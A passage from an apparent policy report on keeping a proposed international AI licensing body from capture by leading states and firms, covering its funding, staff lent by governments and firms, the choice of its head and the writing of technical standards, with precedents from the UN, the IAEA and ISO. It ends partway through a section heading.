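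The ban also has to cover indirect gifts. The WHO Foundation, a separate charity, has raised money for the WHO since 2020. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) recounts how academics and campaigners worried that companies with a conflict of interest would give through it. If a licensee could not pay an examiner's salary but could give to a charity that did, the ban would achieve little. The same applies to the corporate gifts that the World AI Cooperation Organization may accept. And since money is interchangeable, A could offer to pay for the training programme if the members cut dues by the same amount, and later threaten to stop. The treaty should therefore set a minimum amount of funding for licensing work that must come from dues and fees.

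#### Fees that do not depend on the decision

Fees are safest when the body sets a total for the whole industry, divides it by a formula and collects it regardless of the outcome of any one application. If one of the four licensees lost its licence, the other three would each pay $33.3 million instead of $25 million, and the budget would stay at $200 million. Recommending a refusal would therefore not reduce the examiners' funding. The other firms would pay more but have one fewer competitor.

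Fees should rise with the amount of computing a firm uses, because equal fees would be a serious barrier for a small new developer. All four licensees could still jointly refuse to pay, or lobby their governments for a lower total. Making each firm's home state liable for its unpaid fees would help protect the body against a joint refusal, but not against lobbying. The money should never go directly to the people who evaluate a particular firm's model.

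#### Taking away votes

Many organisations suspend a member's vote when it falls too far behind on its dues, and the United Nations does so once a member owes two years' worth. Under that rule, A could withhold almost $160 million from the example body, four-fifths of a year's budget, before losing its vote.

The penalty works on members that want to stay and are able to pay. Iran owed $3.29 million before the WHO's assembly in May 2026 and risked losing its vote, but it paid enough to keep it, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. Nine poorer countries, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, had already lost theirs. The members also agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid, but this is unlikely to sway the US government, which says it has already left.

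So the rule tends to silence poor states, while a rich one can deliberately pay late and stay just inside the limit. A licensing body could excuse members that can't pay, as the United Nations sometimes does, and apply a much shorter limit to leading states, perhaps six months. It also has leverage that other organisations lack, because A's firms need its approval. If it stopped accepting new applications from firms whose home state was more than six months behind, those firms would press A to pay. Existing licences should stay in force for as long as the examiners consider the systems safe, because withdrawing them over late payments would be using a safety power to collect debts.

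## Hiring staff and borrowing them from governments and firms

Even with a secure budget, a licensing body has to find people who can test a frontier model. Most of them work for the firms that need licences, and many of the others work for leading states. A firm or government can offer to lend staff for a year or two, and a new body with unfilled posts will find the offer hard to refuse.

### How a loan can tilt a decision

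Suppose a licensee in B lends the example body an engineer, keeps paying her salary and holds her job open. She could still favor the firm even if she takes no bribes and nobody there tells her what to write. She helped design its safety tests, so a rival's different method may look careless to her. In two years she will go back to managers whose model she has examined. She also reads drafts of new testing rules months before other firms see them, and may let details slip to old colleagues.

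The firm's control over whom it lends probably matters more, because it can benefit the firm even if the person lent is impartial. The firm can send someone who honestly believes in light regulation and not send its sharpest internal critics. If that person turns out to be strict, the firm can decline to extend the loan and offer someone else.

The standard protection is Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority. Member states also promise not to try to influence them. A similar article in the licensing body's treaty would stop B's technology ministry from contacting the engineer to influence a case. It would do little else, because she already knows what her employer would like. In the 1990s the UN also took on hundreds of people whom Article 100 did not bind.

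### Free officers for UN peacekeeping

UN peacekeeping grew quickly after the Cold War, but the headquarters in New York had few people who could plan a military operation. In February 1993 the General Assembly encouraged the secretary-general to invite states to lend qualified staff. Their governments kept paying them, so the UN called them "gratis personnel". Within a couple of years, military officers on loan made up nearly a quarter of the peacekeeping department's 400-odd staff, according to McClure and Orlov (1999), in *Is the UN Peacekeeping Role in Eclipse?* Both were American army officers, one who had worked in the department and one who worked at the US mission to the UN, so their account gives one side of the dispute that followed.

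As of 31 October 1996, governments were lending the UN 141 officers for peacekeeping and 112 people for the commission that was disarming Iraq, with smaller groups in humanitarian work and at the war crimes tribunals. About 80 per cent of the loaned staff came from developed countries, according to a United Nations (1997) summary of the secretary-general's report. Most remained employees of their governments and did not answer to the secretary-general, although those who signed an agreement with the UN took on duties much like those of its staff. The UN mostly accepted governments' nominees without checking their backgrounds itself.

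The officers also cost the UN money. Governments paid about $12.5 million a year for the 124 who worked at headquarters, and the UN spent about a third as much on their offices, equipment and travel.

In a March 1997 debate, developing countries attacked the UN's use of staff on loan from governments (United Nations, 1997). Tanzania, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said that only rich states could afford to keep people in New York. Of the 63 loaned staff at the tribunals, one came from the group's 132 members. Some loaned staff had represented the secretary-general in dealings with member states, and others had an advantage when they applied for permanent jobs. Pakistan's delegate could not see what special expertise the logistics division needed. Cuba accused some governments of wanting to infiltrate the secretariat and obtain sensitive information.

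Tanzania's most useful point for a licensing body was that some of the states defending the loans were also pressing hardest for cuts to the UN's budget. A state that does both helps create the vacancy that its own officer then fills. In the example body, A could block money for new examiners and then offer to lend ten.

The American delegate replied that the UN would never have filled the posts in time through normal recruitment, and that missions might have been in danger. He had a point, since delegates in 1998 cited an internal estimate that the UN took 460 days on average to recruit someone (United Nations 1998).

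The General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243 without a vote on 15 September 1997. As summarised in the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), it allowed the UN to borrow staff in only two cases: for very specialised expertise that it lacked, once members had approved a budget, and for temporary help with new or expanded tasks. The UN had to end all other loans. Loaned staff would have the same obligations as other staff, including those in Article 100. The UN had to tell all members when it needed loaned staff and select them openly.

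#### What the phase-out cost

The secretary-general first planned to finish the phase-out by the end of 1999. He warned in the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) that a sudden large withdrawal would "seriously jeopardize" the peacekeeping department's work. But the United Nations (1998) reported that in April 1998 the department's head, Bernard Miyet, brought the date forward by a year and proposed to replace the officers with 106 paid posts open to all countries. McClure and Orlov believe he was offering the critics the officers' early departure in return for their votes on the new posts. Members eventually agreed on 28 February 1999.

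The department met that deadline, but the departing officers had little or no time with their replacements. McClure and Orlov expected the department's planning to suffer for many months, if not longer. According to the United Nations, Miyet told delegates that the department had recruited the replacements with unprecedented speed and due regard to geography. Both accounts could be true, since officers who were recruited quickly could still lack their predecessors' knowledge.

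The phase-out also came at a bad time, as the UN set up large missions in Kosovo, East Timor, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1999. Spending on headquarters support for peacekeeping, with loaned staff counted at full cost, fell from $52.8 million to $41 million in the year of the phase-out. A panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi (United Nations, 2000) found 32 military officers at headquarters supporting about 27,000 troops. It observed that lost experience can take a long time to rebuild, as the department had "painfully learned in the past two years". The panel didn't explicitly blame the phase-out in that passage, and thin budgets clearly contributed.

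Nobody in this dispute showed that loaned officers had swayed particular decisions in their own governments' favour, so the case does not meet the test for capture. There is some evidence of a tilt towards NATO, however. Of the 111 officers on loan in June 1997, 69 came from NATO countries, and McClure and Orlov write that many of the department's procedures took on a NATO flavour. They regret the loss of an American "opportunity to influence events". They also defend loans with the good point that officers with careers elsewhere did not depend on UN managers for promotion and could speak freely.

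### Loaned inspectors in Iraq

UNSCOM, the commission disarming Iraq, relied mainly on people whom governments lent to it and paid. In March 1999, Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that for three years American intelligence services had placed agents and listening equipment in UNSCOM's teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. By his account, UNSCOM did not know of this or benefit from it. Springer recounts in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that American technicians had installed a system to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and had hidden antennas in it.

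The US government declined to comment on that report. It had already admitted to a separate eavesdropping operation, which it said was meant to help the inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, the US gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy only that operation's intercepts about disarmament.

The United States used the inspectors' access for its own ends, but the reports do not show that it changed any of UNSCOM's findings, so this case also falls short of capture as defined here. It was at least as damaging as capture, though. Iraq was already blocking inspections, and the reports strengthened the case of those who wanted to abolish the commission. If one of A's examiners copied files from B's laboratories, B would have a strong reason to refuse entry to all the other examiners.

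UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, hired differently. Its staffing plan (United Nations 2000) put most staff on the UN payroll under Article 100. UNMOVIC would also keep lists of extra specialists, who had to complete its training and would serve on UN contracts. Unpaid experts could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. In 2002 a British minister told the UK Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the British government which Britons it employed.

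Replacing UNSCOM with UNMOVIC again meant losing experienced staff, as about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. But Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002, so UNMOVIC had more than two years to recruit and train. When its inspectors went in, they found no evidence that Iraq had revived its banned weapons programmes. The US government did not welcome this finding, but searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles. This is an encouraging precedent for putting inspectors on the licensing body's own payroll, though that body is unlikely to have two years to prepare before its first application arrives.

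The IAEA still borrows people, whom it calls cost-free experts. Member states pay for these experts, often through national programmes that support nuclear inspections. The experts typically spend a few years on a specific job, such as developing equipment. Many have an IAEA contract, which places them under the director general's authority, but the donor still decides which jobs to pay for. They can also be harder to count, because the main figures in the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) cover only staff whom the agency appointed by its standard procedures and pays from its regular budget.

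### Do officials serve their home state?

The European Commission has borrowed national officials for decades. They stay on their own government's payroll and receive an allowance in Brussels. Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol surveyed and interviewed current and former seconded officials for *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008). They found that while in Brussels, the officials mainly followed the priorities of their department, their own expertise and the Commission's interests, but that these habits largely faded once the officials went home.

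This suggests that the daily work shapes people more than the source of their salary does. But the officials were describing their own behaviour, and few would admit to favouring their government. They also work among thousands of career Commission staff who have no job waiting elsewhere. A new licensing body with a third of its examiners on loan would have no established culture for them to absorb.

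The political scientist Michal Parízek argues in *Control, Soft Information, and the Politics of International Organizations Staffing* (2017) that states want their nationals on a secretariat's permanent staff as a means of control, and that the secretariat wants them because they understand how their home countries work in ways that official documents don't explain. He and Matthew Stephen later found that the staff of 35 UN bodies became more representative of the world between 1997 and 2015. This kind of data doesn't show whether the staff's decisions favour anyone.

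*Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), by Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider, compared countries' shares of the EU budget in years when they did and did not supply the commissioner for agriculture, who controlled the largest fund. Supplying the commissioner raised a country's share of the whole budget by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year. Commissioners swear to be independent of their governments, much as Article 100 requires. But they are politicians at the top of the organisation, so the result applies more to choosing an organisation's head than to hiring its desk officers.

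### Choosing the head

The head of the IMF has always been a European, though no rule requires it, and the first deputy has always been an American. The board can choose a national of any member by a majority of the votes cast, but Europe and the United States together have nearly half the votes and have long supported each other's candidates. European governments therefore make the real choice before the official selection begins, and the other members can only accept it. In 2019 EU governments picked Kristalina Georgieva in a vote among themselves. She was 66, so the IMF abolished its age limit of 65, and no other country nominated anyone.

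Yukiya Amano narrowly won a contested election to lead the IAEA in 2009. In 2010 *The Guardian* published American diplomatic cables, obtained by WikiLeaks, about his relations with Washington. In one, written shortly before he took office, the US mission in Vienna reported that Amano had told the ambassador he would have to make concessions to developing countries but was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. In an earlier cable, American diplomats had described the months before he took office as a chance to shape his thinking.

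The cables give only the American side, and diplomats like to report success. Amano also had reason to flatter his largest supporter in such a close race. His later record is mixed evidence at best that Washington controlled him. After the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, his inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying, which undercut the American position.

A licensing body could bar nationals of states with licensees from the top job, and require the successful candidate to have support from most of the members without licensees. The loss of expertise would be small, because a head needs judgement and management skill more than laboratory experience. A head limited to a single term of six or seven years would not need to please A or B to win a second one. The dismissal rules proposed after the Bustani case protect a head in office, but candidates make promises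 before they are appointed. Candidates should have to answer members' questions in public, and the treaty should void any promise of a post.

### Competing with the laboratories for staff

In 2022 about 71 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and 20 per cent into universities, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. A decade earlier the two shares were roughly equal. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best-staffed government testing body, advertised research jobs at up to £145,000 (about $190,000). *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of that year that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times the institute's top advertised pay.

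Some people accept the lower pay because they care about the work. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, went to lead research at the British institute. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at its American counterpart in 2024. Others move from government to the firms. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He said he would give the pay to charity, and a vetting committee barred him from lobbying the government for the firms until two years after he left office.

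None of these moves shows that anyone favoured a future employer. The best evidence that examiners sometimes do comes from the US patent office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), matched examiners' decisions with their later jobs. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms where they might have hoped to work. These patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

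A study of American bank regulators suggests the opposite. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used published CVs to trace regulators' careers and found that more of them left for industry when enforcement was strict. This fits the idea that banks hire people who understand complicated rules, which would give regulators a reason to be demanding, or at least to write complicated rules. Patent examiners seem the closer comparison for licensing, since they decide individual applications from identifiable firms. The example body has only four licensees, so every examiner would know the likely future employers.

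### Secrets that go home with the staff

Leading states also worry about losing technology to other states. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to the technology of frontier laboratories. They argue that certification would ease this fear. Under direct licensing, by contrast, one state's nationals could be reading the files of another state's firms.

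The laboratories already employ many foreigners. The second *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top researchers working at American institutions, slightly more had taken their first degree in China than in the United States. Firms' own staff also leak secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. An international examiner would add one more risk, but governments are likely to take it seriously. The United States has already gone as far as cutting foreigners off from two Anthropic models, in a directive of June 2026.

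However, if A could protect secrets by keeping B's nationals away from its firms, most of those firms' examiners might come from A, which would make capture easier. The IAEA lets a state object to individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this power to exclude about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in Iran. A licensing body could limit each state to a few objections a year and let its head overrule those based only on nationality. The best lead examiner for sensitive files would be from C, D or E, if those countries had enough qualified people.

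### Safeguards and what they cost in expertise

The most important safeguard is for the body to pay its examiners itself. If it offers only public-sector salaries, it will lose many of the best candidates. Suppose the example body needs 50 senior specialists and pays $750,000 for each, three times the cost of an ordinary examiner. The extra $25 million is an eighth of its budget. Even that pay would not match what the laboratories offer, so the body would still depend on people who want the work for its own sake. Paying staff directly also doesn't guarantee their loyalty. Soviet nationals at the UN drew UN salaries during the Cold War but had to hand over part of them to their government, according to a 1985 report by the US Senate's intelligence committee.

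Staff who come from a licensee should also have to sell their shares in it, because an examiner with a million dollars of a licensee's stock has a financial interest in its next licence. Selling can be difficult when the firm is not listed on a stock exchange, and some people would turn the job down rather than sell early. The body should also read any agreement they signed on leaving the firm. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away former staff's vested equity if they criticised the company.

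Limits on loaned staff need to count a state and its firms as one lender. Suppose the example body has 200 technical staff, accepts at most 20 on loan and takes no more than four from any one lender. A's government and two firms based there could supply 12 of the 20 if they counted as three lenders, but only four if they counted as one. Counting them together means the body will sometimes have to refuse a fifth specialist from A who knows a new kind of test better than anyone else. The limit could be higher for the first three years and then fall on a fixed schedule, with money for each replacement approved in advance and a handover of several months. The UN's phase-out of loaned staff went badly because it lacked both.

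Staff on loan from governments or firms should not work on licence decisions, read applications or supervise anyone who does. They could still build testing tools and teach permanent staff. This restriction does the most harm when a model behaves in a way that only laboratory engineers understand. Examiners could then send written questions to a loaned specialist whose firm has no stake in the case, and keep the answers on file. With four licensees competing with one another, examiners may not find such a firm.

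A licensing body could keep a public register of loaned staff at little cost. The United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* calls for reports every two years on loaned staff's nationality, length of service, department and work. Before the UN's phase-out of such staff, a delegate complained that members got "different figures at different times", according to the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*. A licensing body should publish these details at least every quarter, along with the lender's name and who pays. It would be better to leave permanent staff off the register, because naming every examiner would help foreign spies and company recruiters. It would also be worth giving the body the freedom UNMOVIC had not to tell governments which permanent staff it has hired.

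Waiting periods are more expensive. A one-year ban on joining any licensee would keep a departing examiner out of most of the frontier industry, and skills in this field go out of date quickly. Good candidates might not apply unless the body paid them during the wait. If 20 examiners left each year on salaries of $200,000, paying them for the year would cost $4 million, or 2 per cent of the budget. That seems reasonable given the patent study. New recruits should also stay off their old employer's applications for two years, although this would leave some of their best knowledge unused.

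In 1997 the General Assembly also asked the secretary-general to make loaned staff wait six months before taking UN posts, according to the United Nations. The wait prevents a loan from becoming a way around normal hiring for permanent jobs. A licensing body should probably not copy it, because a loaned examiner who resigns from the lender and wins an open competition has given up the job that divided her loyalty.

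Training people from states without licensees would do more in the long run than any of these restrictions, since it enlarges the pool from which the body can hire, but it needs secure funding. The UN had a trust fund to sponsor officers from developing countries, but by October 1996 it had supported only four people. If the example body took 30 trainees a year for two years, each costing as much as an ordinary examiner, it would spend $15 million a year and get no trained examiners until the third year. The laboratories would hire away some of the graduates. The body could ask graduates to work for it for three years or repay part of the cost, though a firm that wanted a graduate badly enough would cover the repayment.

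## Writing technical standards with industry

A licensing body's examiners need a technical standard, a document that sets out what to test and which results are good enough. Independent experts are as scarce for writing standards as for examining, so the body will probably need licensees to help write the rules it later applies to them.

### How a test can decide who gets a licence

Suppose the example body's treaty requires only that a model not be "readily capable" of attacking computer networks. A committee turns this into a set of hacking tasks, and a model fails if it completes more than 10 per cent of them. The committee must also decide how many tries a model gets at each task. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the model's chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

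| Model | Tasks completed with one try | Tasks completed with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 9.6% |
| Q | 3% | 26.3% |
| R | 6% | 46.1% |

All three models pass if the test allows one try, but only P passes if it allows ten. Q would also pass with ten tries if the committee raised the limit to 30 per cent. Ten tries is the more realistic test because attackers can try many times. But an engineer from Q's developer could object in good faith that it is slow and expensive, and few ministers would read the clause.

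Car makers in Europe benefited from a weak fuel-consumption test for years. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official fuel consumption with consumption on the road. The average gap for new cars grew from about 9 per cent in 2001 to 42 per cent in 2015, largely because manufacturers had learned to exploit the laboratory test's tolerances. The EU began replacing the test in 2017.

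The definitions in a standard can matter as much as the numbers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, seemed to offer a ready-made way to meet one of the duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission rejected it for that purpose because it found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. If a licensing standard used ISO's definition, examiners could end up checking how well a firm protects itself rather than how well it protects the public.

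### From proposal to international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, works roughly as follows:

1. **Proposal.** A national body or a partner organisation proposes a standard. Work starts if enough members vote for it and four or five of them promise an expert. The proposer often brings a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes to it.
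2. **Working draft.** A small group of experts writes the text under a convenor and an editor. National bodies nominate the experts, but their employers usually pay for their time and travel.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments, and the experts decide which to accept.
4. **Draft standard.** Each national body has one vote. Approval takes two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.
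5. **Final vote.** Members can say only yes or no. ISO can skip this vote if the draft needs no technical changes.

Attending meetings in person is expensive. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates for civil society, had to report on SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney from the meeting's documents because none of its contributors could go in person.

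Giving each country one vote does not stop a company from trying to influence several countries' votes at once. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO and IEC to adopt its format for office documents. More than 20 firms, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee just before it voted and helped pass a yes vote. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for doing so. The Swedish body annulled the vote, officially because one company had voted twice. That September the format won the support of only 53 per cent of participating members, short of the two-thirds required, but after revisions it passed in 2008 with 75 per cent. Microsoft complained that its rival IBM had organised the opposition, so both sides probably lobbied.

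States have used the same procedures. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written a method for generating random numbers, pushed it through ISO and become the standard's sole editor. The method appeared to contain a back door that would let the agency break encryption. Two Microsoft researchers had been able to point out the weakness in 2007 because the method was public. When the NSA later proposed two new encryption methods, experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and elsewhere distrusted its motives, and ISO rejected them in 2018. National votes did eventually work as a check, but only after delegates had learned from the scandal what to look for.

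### The European committee on AI

In June 2021 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. The European Commission has asked it for standards on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. These standards don't cover frontier models as such, for which the EU has a separate code of practice. JTC 21 is therefore a guide more to how a licensing body might draft its rules than to what those rules should say.

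These standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm following it complies with the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. A lenient standard therefore makes it harder for them to act against a dangerous product.

#### Who comments last

Experts join through their national standards bodies. The experts' working groups draft a text, collect comments from the committee and revise it. The draft then goes to a public Enquiry, in which national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, as Smith describes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Seventeen partner organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, can also comment. Normally a Formal Vote follows, and then the Commission decides whether to cite the standard.

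Dealing with comments is the slow part of the work. A draft on risk management received more than 1,300, and one on quality management more than 1,100, according to ETUC. At five minutes each, 1,300 comments would take 108 hours of meetings. After the first round, the risk management group still had more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions, ETUC reported in December 2025. A company that pays someone to attend every meeting can defend its wording whenever it comes up, while a volunteer may only manage to send the original comment.

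The committee also missed its deadlines. Slides in a Council of the EU document show the target moving from April 2025 to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted in response in October 2025. A small group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its Enquiry vote, the committee could publish it without a Formal Vote and leave the comments for the next edition.

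This favours whoever could afford to take part earlier. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that it could undermine consensus. However, the working groups still saw the drafts before the Enquiry, and national bodies could still vote no. ETUC noted that the committee's chair also drew up a plan to address the experts' concerns.

By July 2026 the committee had published the quality management standard, one of the main standards the Commission asked for, but those on risk management and trustworthiness were still drafts, according to a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July. The committee apparently did not use the shortcut, because the stage record for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a vote on formal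 approval closing on 11 June. That record, from before publication, listed the standard as not yet harmonised, so it did not yet give firms the legal presumption.

The shortcut is nevertheless becoming the default. Under reforms set out in CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* and phased in from late 2026, a standard that passes Enquiry will go straight to publication unless the committee makes technical changes, which will require a Formal Vote. Good late comments could then be inconvenient for a committee, because accepting one would mean another vote.

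Late standards have also helped delay legal duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties until standards and other support were available. The law that followed moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Firms gained at least 16 months, partly because a standards committee on which many of them sit was late. But nobody has shown that firms caused the delay to gain this time. ETUC reported that the Commission mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

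### What head counts can show

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that industry dominates JTC 21. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying and wants tighter rules for standards bodies. It counted 143 members, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent (reported for Euronews by Kroet, 2025, in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Almost a quarter of that group represented American companies. The committee's membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, so the campaigners had to identify employers from other sources.

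The European Commission cites a 2025 survey by JTC 21 of its members, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This may conflict less than it seems to with the campaigners' list, where the companies' share would fall to 38 per cent if the 24 consultants counted themselves as independents. The survey relied on members' own descriptions, and the committee has not published the full results. Neither count covers everyone involved. More than 300 experts gathered for the committee's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, with over 1,000 more in national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025).

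A head count also doesn't show who changed the text. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli came closer to measuring influence in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) by surveying firms in the United States and Europe about international product standards. European firms generally learned of new proposals earlier and reported more success in shaping them. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to most European countries having a single national body that passes information between domestic firms and international standards bodies, while the United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations. Money and technical skill helped, but firms that heard about a standard late often could not catch up.

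These are firms' own accounts of their success, in industries older than AI. They compare companies with one another, so they don't show whether the public lost. Still, the finding suggests that a licensing body should announce each proposal to all its members on the same day, early enough for C, D and E to find an expert before drafting starts.

Early proposals matter most when nobody submits a competing one. In 2019 the *Financial Times* examined documents from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, on standards for surveillance technology such as facial recognition. Chinese companies had submitted every proposal in the previous three years, and the members had approved about half. Poorer countries often adopt ITU standards as national policy because they can't afford to write their own. The count doesn't show that the approved standards were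 bad, or that anyone stopped other firms from submitting proposals. When Huawei and its partners proposed a new design for the internet's basic protocols, also in 2019, European and American opponents organised against it, and the ITU did not adopt the design.

Company representatives can also join government delegations. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, lets each member choose its delegation. InfluenceMap, a group that presses companies on climate policy, found in 2017 that 31 per cent of the states at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that about a quarter of all delegates came from industry. A private company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, one of the world's largest, and the company's staff have also represented the country.

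The IMO was long slow to limit greenhouse gases from ships, so the presence of these delegates is at least suspicious. But in October 2025 its members voted by 57 to 49 to postpone a charge on ships' emissions for a year, after the United States had threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions. The main shipowners' association, the International Chamber of Shipping, had wanted the charge adopted. A rule that kept firms out of delegations would not have stopped a leading state from making such threats.

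### Influence before the drafting starts

Much of the lobbying happens before a standards committee has a standard to write. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly about the United States. They showed each expert a list of ways firms might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

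| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting included companies promoting their own safety policies as the model for regulation and choosing how to measure harm. A former congressional staff member said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than their opponents. One European expert mentioned attempts to raise the computing thresholds in the AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Deliberate obstruction came up in only one interview, where the concern was that companies might be delaying the work of AI standards bodies.

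Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three interviews discussed the use of regulation against competitors. Most interviewees did not think that firms had already captured US policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that they had. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews show which channels experts worried about, but not which ones changed a law. The findings may also not apply to an international body, where a firm has to win over several governments.

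*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much less cautious. It treats capture as a present fact and governments as complicit, describes the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law, and takes tactics for uncovering and resisting capture from experience with other industries. The two papers have partly different purposes. Wei and colleagues asked which channels to watch while the rules were still under debate, while Birhane and colleagues want to help people fight back. Evidence of interference is enough for that, but it doesn't by itself show whether several decisions departed from a public purpose in the same direction, which is the second of the four test questions.

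### Does licensing protect the firms that already have a licence?

Many economists would worry more about strict standards than weak ones. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose meeting the example body's standards costs any developer $60 million a year. A new firm in E expects to earn $50 million a year before that cost, so it stays out. Its entry would have cut each licensee's annual profit by $100 million. Each of the four licensees pays $60 million but avoids losing $100 million, so the rule leaves it $40 million a year better off.

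Such firms rarely have to argue for the rule alone. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using the example of American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal alcohol when the shops were shut. Politicians could cite the moral argument while pleasing both groups. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, comparing safety campaigners to the Baptists and the large laboratories to the bootleggers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, though he also said the rules should spare smaller companies.

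*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that this process need not be corrupt or limited to AI firms. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could also press a central regulator to hold back systems that threaten their incomes. This warning matters for a licensing body because even members without licensees have professions to protect. The example body's purpose is narrow, so job losses among a member's accountants would not be grounds for refusing a licence.

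There is some evidence that compliance costs favour large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers and mostly dropped small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of these changes faded by the end of the year, but they lasted in advertising.

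However, a rule can raise costs, help incumbents and still be worth having. Suppose the example body's standards cost the four licensees a total of $240 million a year, and weaker competition costs their customers another $500 million. If the standards cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, they prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year, more than their total cost of $740 million. If they cut it by only half a point, they prevent $500 million, which is less than they cost. The licensees' extra profit is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to judge whether the standards are worth having. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which regards AI as especially prone to capture, likewise accepts that this does not make all regulation futile.

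People who warn about capture may have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that would have to comply, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate actors whose accusations of capture seem self-serving. One of their interviewees thought barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That is probably right for the largest models, but it would no longer hold if the rules also covered cheaper ones. A licensing body can reduce the problem by exempting small models and offering new developers free use of its test facilities. In the example, $60 million of such help would let the firm in E compete without weakening the standard.

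### The case for letting firms write

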